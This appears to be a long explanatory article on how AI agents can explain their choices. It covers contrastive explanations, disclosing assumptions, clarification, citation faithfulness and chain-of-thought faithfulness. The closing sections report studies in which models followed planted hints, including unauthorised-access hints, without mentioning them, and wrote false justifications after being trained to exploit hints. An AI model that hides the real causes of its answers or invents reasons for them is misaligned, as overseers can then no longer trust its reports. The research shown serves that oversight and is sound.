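People don't necessarily prefer the more useful form of explanation. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017), a robot explained its actions to children and adults in terms of either goals or beliefs. Adults were significantly more inclined than children to prefer the goal-based explanations. But this preference doesn't show that goal-based explanations help people catch errors, and a designer who followed it might leave out the sentence the teacher needed.

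#### Why this rather than that

A third form compares the choice with an alternative. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed research by philosophers and psychologists on explanation. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) summarises his main findings. Explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another; selected, because people expect only some of the reasons; and social, because people explain in conversation, where the listener can ask for more.

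*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses the contrast to shorten explanations. In its example, an agent wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has better coffee in her office, but it is available only if she is in. A shop sells good coffee. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen.

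The agent's full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it prefers its own card to a colleague's, and it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", two parts remain: it had its own card, and it prefers to use that one. The algorithm drops any part that doesn't help distinguish the two options. Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so it drops the reasons for choosing the kitchen.

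Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of goals and actions to see how much this shortens explanations. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however much the full one grew.

Winikoff also tested the explanations on 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones, with a median of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot. When participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive version in two of six scenarios and the full version in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation covered only why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to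 flip. Winikoff suspects that nobody had expected a toss, and recommends letting the user name the alternative.

That advice fails for hidden assumptions, where the agent has to supply the alternative itself. The teacher did not know that non-resident prices existed, so could not have asked why the agent had used the resident ones.

It can do so only if it has the alternative available. Pat Langley and colleagues, who study what they call explainable agency, describe four functions of such an agent, also summarised by Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues. The agent evaluates several candidate solutions, stores those evaluations, retrieves the relevant ones when someone asks, and puts them into words. The aquarium agent may have failed at the first function. Better wording can't make up for that, so the agent needs to calculate the non-resident total as well.

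With that figure, the explanation for the teacher could be:

> The tickets will cost $900 if everyone in the group lives in the state, and $1,298 if nobody does. You didn't say where people live, so I calculated the $900 by assuming they are all residents. Each out-of-state child adds $7 and each out-of-state adult adds $8. The prices are from the aquarium's admissions page.

The teacher can now work out the price for a mixed group without asking again. The explanation includes no reason for assuming residents rather than non-residents, because the run contains none. If the agent added "School groups are usually local", it would be making up a reason after the fact, even though the explanation would sound more helpful.

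### Showing several paths after the run

The aquarium page had two price lists, few enough to describe in a sentence. Other tasks involve many choices that combine into dozens of possible results. For these tasks, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose Agentic Path Maps, which show the paths an agent could have taken and the result of each.

They tested the idea with 48 people who knew some statistics. Each participant considered two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and the other about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. Experts had devised nine defensible ways to analyse each dataset, and the results ranged from negative to positive. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing analyses they understood to be AI-generated. They saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine for the other.

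The single analysis was always the one with the lowest or the highest result. This let the researchers measure how far a defensible but extreme answer pulls people towards it, using a standard measure called Weight of Advice:

$$\text{Weight of Advice} = \frac{\text{final belief} - \text{initial belief}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{initial belief}}$$

A person who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a Weight of Advice of 4/8, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

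| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Uncertainty interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of Advice on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | +103 to +173 |
| Mental load from the task's complexity (scale of 1 to 9) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Mental load from the presentation (1 to 9) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| Productive mental effort (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

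There is clear evidence that seeing alternatives made people rely less on an extreme result, though it also took them more than two extra minutes and somewhat increased their mental load. The evidence that they also thought more productively is weak.

Half of the participants saw nine analyses and the other half saw three: the lowest, the median and the highest. Seeing nine rather than three lowered the Weight of Advice by a further 0.08 and took 26 seconds longer, but the intervals for both differences include zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call showing a small sample of analyses a promising middle ground. That seems reasonable, though 24 people per group are too few to establish that three analyses work as well as nine.

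The baseline probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary use. An agent's single answer will often lie near the middle of the range, where sticking to it does less harm. The nine paths also came from human experts, whereas an agent would have to find the alternatives itself and use computing resources to run them.

Still, few participants would have found the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or model, and another ten wanted to change one without saying how.

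### Catching assumptions during the run

A path map is made after the agent finishes its work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to reveal the agent's assumptions while it was still working. They first interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watch the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, but most found the traces unreadable. One participant with no technical background said of the agent, "I basically trust it."

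The researchers then built Sidecar, a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the agent's own. When the user sends a request, Sidecar starts collecting the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning, the code as it arrives, and previews of the result. A small, fast language model searches this material for choices the agent made that the user's prompt did not specify, such as a page layout or a formula. Each choice becomes a "decision card" with a snippet of the evidence behind it. Sidecar waits for a minimum amount of evidence before it extracts decisions, and it withdraws outdated suggestions. It also produces "explore cards" that suggest features or directions the user has not considered. Sidecar cannot change the agent's work, and the user decides whether to pass anything on to the agent.

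Sixteen people used agents to make short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. Sidecar displayed 54 decisions and 58 suggestions for exploration, and participants opened 40% of them. While the agent was still running, six participants discovered decisions they did not want. One realised from Sidecar's cards what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood this only after seeing the finished interface.

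Participants said they made more progress during the wait with Sidecar (a median of 5 out of 7, against 2 without it) and considered more alternatives (6 against 4). But their rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Some of the effort went into cards that were irrelevant to them. One designer saw cards about an algorithm, which they had been happy to leave to the agent. They would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and the font. Another participant felt pushed into making small and big decisions at the same time.

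The study measured what people noticed and how they felt, but did not establish whether their videos and web tools turned out better. It also tested the decision cards together with the explore cards and the chat, so how much the decision cards contributed is unknown.

Sidecar suits runs that last about a minute or more, since the typical wait in the study was 72 seconds. The aquarium run took eight seconds, so a card about residency would have appeared at about the same time as the answer. The agent might as well have stated the assumption in the answer.

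### Asking first

An agent could also ask before it assumes anything. *Ask or Assume?* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, tested this on software faults whose descriptions lacked important details. One agent looked for missing information while another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, reports 54.8% when the agent could not ask and 70.4% when it had the full description. By asking, the pair therefore did nearly as well as an agent that had the full description.

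According to the same article, the pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three each. A different model, Kimi K2.6, had the same 69.4% success rate but asked questions on 87% of the tasks, nearly nine each. A user would notice the difference in the number of questions.

Clarifying questions helped less in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), where one round raised the success rate on vague programming tasks from 36.4% to 46.8%, and about four rounds raised it to 51.3%. A language model that knew the correct answer played the user, so real users might help less. The questions made the generated programs consistent with one another, but in many cases their shared solution was wrong.

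It also matters when an agent gets the information it needs. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld a detail from each task and then supplied it at a set point in the run. On one benchmark, agents that learned a detail about the goal after 10% of the run succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, compared with 40% if they never learned it. When they learned it after 30% of the run, the figure fell to 50%, and after 70% the information no longer helped. Details about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through the run.

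Clarification after the midpoint of a run had mixed effects in Gulati and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that it is always worse than none. Providing information about data very late lowered success from 33% to 25%. In a code repair task, however, providing a missing rule or limit 90% of the way through the run raised success from 56% to 68%.

When the agents were free to ask, they used that freedom badly. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates may be out of date.

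#### Asking or disclosing

Both approaches depend on the agent noticing that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggle to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. In tests by Wen and colleagues, agents most often answered incomplete questions with no sign of having noticed the gap. Agents that did notice usually stated an assumption and carried on.

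In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing. There are two reasons to doubt that this result is a strong argument against disclosure. Agents may state assumptions mainly when the request is especially unclear, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The test also graded the first answer, before any user could read the assumption and correct it, and disclosure only helps if someone reads it and responds.

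Whether the agent should ask first or disclose its assumption afterwards depends largely on how hard a wrong guess is to undo. The aquarium agent could not have asked about residency at the start, because it learned that there were two price lists only when it read the page. By then, one extra calculation could cover both cases and the teacher could read the result when convenient, so disclosure is the better option. The agent should ask about residency before buying the tickets, however, because a refund may be impossible. A long research report falls in between, since the user can order another, but only after reading the first one and working out what went wrong. An early question is worth the interruption if the whole report depends on the answer.

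### Which assumptions deserve a sentence

Even a short run involves dozens of assumptions, and a user who has to read them all will probably miss the important one. Decision theory offers a way to choose which ones to show. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when an agent should ask a question, and the same reasoning works for deciding when to disclose an assumption.

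Let $\theta$ stand for what the user really wants, $b(\theta)$ for the probability that the agent assigns to it, and $U(\theta, a)$ for how good action $a$ would be in that case. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

A question $q$ may receive different answers $y$, each of which would change the agent's beliefs to $b_y$. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

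$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent should ask only if this value exceeds $c$, the cost of the user's time and effort.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the whole class lives in the state and a 20% chance that nobody does, and that each dollar of error in the total counts as a loss of one. Quoting $900 has an expected loss of 0.2 × 398, or $79.60. Quoting $1,298 has an expected loss of 0.8 × 398, or $318.40. The agent's best guess is therefore $900, and $V(b)$ is −79.60. Once it knows the answer, the loss is zero, so the information is worth $79.60, which is the chance that the user would choose otherwise multiplied by the size of the change.

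For disclosure, $c$ is the effort of reading a sentence. Here is how some assumptions in the aquarium run might compare, with invented probabilities and amounts:

| Assumption | Chance that the user would choose otherwise | Change in the total | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone lives in the state | 20% | $398 | $79.60 |
| The teacher means the local aquarium, not one in another city | 1% | $600 | $6.00 |
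| The teacher will pay at the desk and avoid an online booking fee | 40% | $3 | $1.20 |

Only the residency assumption clearly deserves a sentence. Ranking the assumptions only by how likely the teacher is to disagree would wrongly put the booking fee first, and ranking them only by their effect on the total would wrongly put the choice of aquarium first. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes a related point about questions. It shows that a fixed threshold based only on how likely the user is to need help is not guaranteed to give the best decision. It also shows that an answer has no value if it would not change the agent's beliefs, what it is allowed to do, or the value of its options. The order in which the agent looked up the two ticket prices can stay in the trace.

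The dollar amount only approximates what matters to the user. A non-resident class would owe the extra $398 whatever the agent wrote, so the harm comes from learning about the charge at the ticket desk. That harm would be much smaller for a school with money to spare.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat the best alternative, including methods they had tuned by hand. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, but the rule doesn't depend on the model.

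The probabilities are harder to obtain. Dong and colleagues have the language model state them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) estimates the chance that the user will correct the agent as one minus the probability of the agent's most likely interpretation, which gives 20% for the residency assumption. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate the request from 0 to 1, where 0 means the request settles everything and 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. The prompt tells the model to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option.

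All these estimates come from a model that may not have recognized there was a choice to make. If the aquarium agent never considered that the class might come from elsewhere, it would give residency a probability of 100%, and the assumption would drop to the bottom of the list.

Flagging assumptions by how much they affect the total avoids part of this problem. Software could repeat the calculation with every other price listed on the page for the same kind of ticket, and flag the assumption if the total changes by more than a few per cent. Replacing $15 with $22 and $25 with $33 raises the total by 44%, so the software would flag the assumption however confident the model was. This check would miss a group discount on a page that the agent never opened, because it can only try alternatives that appear in the trace.

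## Tying a recommendation to its inputs and sources

The revised explanation for the teacher contains two totals, a condition and a reference to the admissions page. To check it, a reader needs to know what each claim is based on. The ticket prices are on the page, but the totals and the assumption about residency are not.

### Four kinds of ground

A claim can rest on the user's own words, the text of a source, the output of a tool, or something the model supplied itself, usually from its training. The original aquarium run contains all four:

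| Ground | Claim | Where to look | What could be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's words | The group has 50 children and 6 adults | Step 1, the request | The teacher may have miscounted |
| Source | A resident child pays $15 | Step 4, the page text | The page may be out of date |
| Tool | The total is $900 | Step 5, the calculation | The inputs may be the wrong ones |
| Model | Everyone lives in the state | Nowhere in the trace | Only the teacher can tell |

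"According to the aquarium's website, your tickets will cost $900" blurs all four. It credits the aquarium with a total that the aquarium never gave, and the assumption about residency disappears behind the aquarium's name. This version keeps them apart:

> You asked about 50 children and 6 adults. The aquarium's page lists state resident prices of $15 per child and $25 per adult, so the total is $900. I assumed that everyone is a resident.

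Claims from the model's training are the easiest to present as sourced, because the model can usually find a page that agrees with them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out. In a short explanation, the label "from general knowledge, not checked" would be enough.

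### From a passage to a citation

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Wallat and colleagues tested a fairly typical setup. Their software cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and put the page's title at the start of each. For every question, a keyword search picked 30 passages, a second program reranked them, and the model received the top five.

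Each passage needs an identifier that stays with it through the run. The model writes the identifier next to a claim, and the application turns it into a link. *CITECHOICE* (2026) includes typical instructions that tell a search agent to cite factual claims and use only identifiers that the search tool returned. Ordinary code can check that an identifier exists, but a person or a model has to check that the passage supports the claim. That model is often trained for natural language inference, which means judging whether one text implies another.

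Some providers build part of this into their interfaces. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one that works with all its active models. The developer supplies documents and switches citations on, and the software divides PDFs and plain text into sentences. The answer comes back in blocks, each with a list of the passages that support it. For the aquarium page, saved as plain text, one block might contain the following (the field names are real and the values invented):

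```
text:              "A child's ticket costs $15"
cited_text:        "State residents: child $15, adult $25. "
document_title:    "Admissions"
document_index:    0
start_char_index:  412
end_char_index:    451
```

For a PDF, the location is a range of pages instead of characters. The model outputs only a compact reference, which the software converts into the quoted text and its location. According to Anthropic, the interface never returns a citation to a document or location that the developer didn't provide, but it doesn't guarantee that every claim will have a citation. The developer can attach a title and background notes to a document. The model can read these but can't cite them, so if residency were mentioned only in the notes, the model could use that information without being able to cite it.

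An agent finds documents during its run, so the developer can't supply them all at the start. Anthropic's *Search results* describes how a tool can instead return its findings as "search result" blocks, so that each citation includes the source and title the tool provided.

#### Adding citations afterwards

An application can also search for passages to cite after the model has written the whole answer. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using mostly the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured coverage, the share of known relevant sources that the answer cited, and a correctness score that combines precision and recall.

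On one set of open questions, the more advanced method of citing after writing reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for citing while writing. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the sources (27% against 74%). The methods differed in more than their timing, so these results don't show how much of each gap is due to timing.

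Wallat and colleagues call citations unfaithful by design if they are added in a separate, later step. Readers can use such a citation to confirm a claim, but it does not show where the model got the claim.

#### Losing the source between agents

In many deep research systems, one agent reads pages, another writes notes, and a main agent assembles the report. If a note contains "$15 per child" but no source identifier, the main agent can only leave the claim uncited or guess at its source.

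Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, sort the resulting errors by comparing each agent's output with its own inputs:

- **Hallucination:** the inputs don't support the claim.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support it, but only through text that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the inputs had citations, and the agent dropped them all.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some citations but not enough to support the whole claim.

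A developer would fix these in different places. Uncited input reliance, for instance, may mean that the agent which wrote the notes needs repair.

### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a report contains 10 claims and 12 citations. The citations fully support 8 of the claims, and 9 of the citations are relevant to theirs:

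$$\text{recall} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75$$

An agent can raise its recall by attaching every source to every claim, but its precision would drop sharply. Citing only its safest claim can raise its precision but would lower its recall. Researchers therefore often report the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, which is about 0.77 here.

These measures became common with the ALCE benchmark, introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). In that paper's tests, the automatic scoring matched human judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. One weakness was that the scoring model could not recognise partial support.

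Newer scoring methods often give partial credit. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives half a point of recall to a partly supported claim. If the two failed claims in the example were partly supported, recall would be 0.9 instead of 0.8. *DEEPRUBRIC* also gives full marks to sentences that need no citation, such as transitions, so a wordy report could score higher on recall without supporting any more claims.

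Neither measure covers what an explanation leaves out, such as the second price list on the aquarium's page.

### How accurate are the citations?

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents by breaking their answers into statements and comparing these with the listed sources. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on questions from a pool of 130. They fetched every cited page and checked whether the link worked, the page was on topic, and the page supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts. A quick look at these citations would be reassuring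 even where the page doesn't support the claim.

The researchers also changed how many tool calls two of the models could make. The share of facts that passed the check fell as the agents searched more:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine many sources. Part of the fall could come from the scoring, which applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage and failed any fact the judge was unsure about. Some failures may therefore be sentences the agent never meant to cite.

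Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and a 2026 benchmark based on real user requests on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The systems, questions and scoring rules all differ, so none of these figures is a general accuracy rate for AI citations.

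#### Where the errors arise

Hirsch and colleagues examined three leading open-source research systems on 20 questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited its internal notes by number instead of citing the sources. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a page that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on general quality, so general quality scores are a poor guide to whether a report's citations are sound.

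In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose in the main agent, and most of those were citation mistakes rather than inventions. The researchers tried two simple repairs on 50 questions:

| AI-Q version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Main agent told not to use uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |
| Main agent given source extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |

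Neither repair noticeably changed the quality of the reports. The five-point gains in recall are promising but not firmly established, because the standard errors are three to four points.

#### Exact quotes that support too little

An exact quote saves the reader from searching a whole page. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, telling them to back every clinical claim with a word-for-word quote. Most models gave exact quotes for over 90% of their claims. But the share of claims with a quote that supported every detail ranged from 13.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78.3% for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98.0% of its claims and fully supported 37.1% of its claims.

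When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, they often found the missing support, and the figure for Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. The model had mostly quoted too little. On the aquarium page, for example, "child $15, adult $25" would be an exact quote but would leave out the words "State residents".

### A correct citation may not be the origin of the claim

All these measures test whether a source supports a claim, which Wallat and colleagues call citation correctness. For a citation to be faithful as well, the source must have causally affected what the model wrote. If a model writes from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then picks a passage that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization.

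To test whether a model cites passages just because their words match its answer, researchers had Command R+, a model designed for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words from a cited statement in the answer into another passage and asked again. For example, a passage that only contains the words "Emperor penguin" isn't evidence about which penguin is largest, so a model that cites it is probably matching words. In runs where the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

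In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model and compared each result with a run without the planted words. This control is important for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere, because a simple count of cited passages would include all of them even without the planted words. For relevant but uncited passages, the planted words drew the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set of web texts. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

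Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading. The planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid that problem by changing the fact itself. On the aquarium page, this would mean replacing $15 with $17 and running the agent again. An agent that used the page would answer $1,000, while one that relied on memory would still answer $900. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. The rate depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% with dates shifted by a few years and 16.3% with dates shifted by more than a century.

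In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A standard support checker could not distinguish the two groups. The rate tended to rise with model size within one family. Nobody has run this test on a frontier model, partly because the study's methods for detecting claims from memory need token probabilities that closed models don't expose.

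The problem also occurs outside web search. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the legal version, in which a model names a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on.

A correct citation is enough for a teacher who only wants to confirm today's price. Where the agent got the price matters more when the source changes, because an agent that answers from memory may quote the old price while linking to the new price list. It also matters to an auditor who asks why the agent made its decision. A citation explains the decision only if changing the source would have changed the decision.

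### Conflicts, empty searches and weak sources

Short explanations tend to sound more settled than the evidence behind them. Venkit and colleagues found that search engines and research agents often gave one-sided answers to debated questions. Deep research modes were less overconfident but still highly one-sided.

When sources conflict, the explanation should name both, say which one the agent used, and give the effect on the result:

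> The aquarium's page lists $15 for a resident child, but a city tourism site lists $13. I used the aquarium's price. With the $13 price, the total would be $800.

A source can also conflict with the model's memory. In about a quarter of cases in tests by Abbas and colleagues, the largest model's output gave both the source's altered fact and the one in its memory, and challenged the source. This is a good way to handle the conflict because the reader learns about it and can look up the answer.

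When a search finds nothing, the explanation should say where the agent looked, so that the user can decide whether to look further. "I found no group discount on the admissions page" is better than "There is no group discount," because a search can miss a lot. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best research agent in the main test found only about 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and newer agents reached 25% in a later test. In the original run, the agent never looked for a discount, so it should say "I didn't check for group discounts."

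To deal with weak sources, Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, used the CRAAP checklist (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose) and scored each criterion from 1 to 4. One social media post scored 4 for currency and relevance, 3 for purpose, 2 for accuracy and 1 for authority.

That adds up to 14 out of 20, not far below the 15.48 average for ChatGPT's references. An overall score would make the post look respectable, so a short explanation should name the specific weakness instead: "The only source I found for the discount is a parent's blog post, and the aquarium's page doesn't mention it." *CITECHOICE* similarly instructs the agent to add caveats when its sources are relevant but imperfect, and to state what is missing instead of guessing.

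### Unearned authority

Critics object that citations make an answer look well researched even if nobody opens the links. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected people's preferences between AI search answers, supports this. People preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient of 0.27) raised their preference almost as much as supporting ones (0.29).

People rarely open the links, either. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. These adults clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a Google AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, so there were plenty of links to click. Many searches are trivial, though, and a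 person about to spend $900 might behave differently.

But when Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, the students clicked few of the references. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5.

Some people check an AI's answers using sources other than the links it supplies. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), the most common number of AI-supplied links used was zero, but 82 participants consulted other sources for all six questions, while 63 never did. Click rates therefore understate how much people check, though they do show that the AI's citations play little part in it.

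The effect also depends on the audience. *SciArena* (2025), a similar comparison for questions about scientific literature, found that its users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people judging research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list.

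The objection is a good reason not to count links as evidence of quality, but removing them would leave careful readers and auditors without a way to trace claims to their sources. Since most users won't check citations, the operator should test each one before displaying it, remove those that fail, and put the supporting words beside the claim. In the teacher's example, those words must include "State residents".

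## Whether the stated reason is the real reason

Suppose the aquarium agent explains that it used the resident prices because school groups usually come from nearby. That may be the real reason, or the agent may use whichever price list comes first on a page. The trace looks the same in both cases. A model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice, whether or not that reason affected the choice, just as it can find a fitting citation for a claim it remembered from training.

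### Changing one factor at a time

To find out whether a factor caused a decision, a researcher changes that factor, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the decision changes. The researcher then checks whether the explanation names the factor.

For the aquarium run, a developer could save the admissions page, swap the two price lists and run the agent on both versions. Models can respond differently to identical input, so each version needs several runs. If the agent uses the resident prices in 18 of 20 runs when they come first and in 6 of 20 when they come second, the order makes a large difference, and an explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out something important. The developer could also test the stated reason by changing the school class to a tour group from abroad. If the agent still quotes resident prices, the idea that school groups are local probably had little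 effect on its choice.

| | Explanation names the factor | Explanation does not name it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision changes | It names a real cause | It omits a real cause |
| Decision stays the same | It credits a factor with no measured effect | It omits nothing important |

The test covers only the factors that someone thought of changing. It can also miss a real cause if the agent had two reasons that were each enough to produce its answer. An agent that favours the first list and also assumes that school groups are local would still answer $900 if the developer removed either one, so neither would seem to matter. The developer can run the test on the original page only if the trace recorded the page's text, which it doesn't do by default.

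### The 2025 hint experiment

In April 2025, Anthropic applied this test to two models that write out their reasoning, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, both now old. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions and then inserted a hint pointing to one of the answers. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or a block of fake metadata containing an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

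The measure counts only answers that the hint influenced:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{hint-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all hint-driven answers}}$$

Averaged over the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more troubling hints, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

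In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification instead. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to the wrong answer, fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

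The researchers also tried to raise the mention rate by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, where it would need its reasoning more. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived. Real tasks rarely come with a planted answer, and the study covered a limited range of hints. The questions were also easy enough that the models could answer them without writing out their reasoning. On a harder task, it might be hard for a model to use information without writing it down.

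The mention rate also depends on more than the model, including the wording of the hint and the judge. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on R1 and found a mention rate of 74.8% instead of 39%. The paper suggests that its hints were more explicit, that the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and that the model judging R1's reasoning used a broader definition of a mention. Even at the higher rate, R1's reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in about one in four hint-driven answers.

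### Omitting a cause and inventing one

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning isn't always unfaithful when it leaves out a hint. They point out that a model's computation is spread across a large network and that any text describing it has to leave things out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unsound. The paper appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in July 2026.

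Researchers reproduced the earlier finding that models often don't mention a hint that determined their answer. In three small open models, at least 80% of hint-driven answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. The researchers then tested the same reasoning in other ways. One test replaced the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would mean the text had contributed to it. Another made the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning. In some models, more than half of the reasoning judged unfaithful for omitting the hint counted as faithful by at least one of these tests.

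#### More than one attempt

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the model would mention the hint if it had several attempts. For each question, let $n$ be the number of attempts in which the hint changed the answer, and $c$ the number of those that mention it. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts mentions the hint, averaged over the questions, is

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

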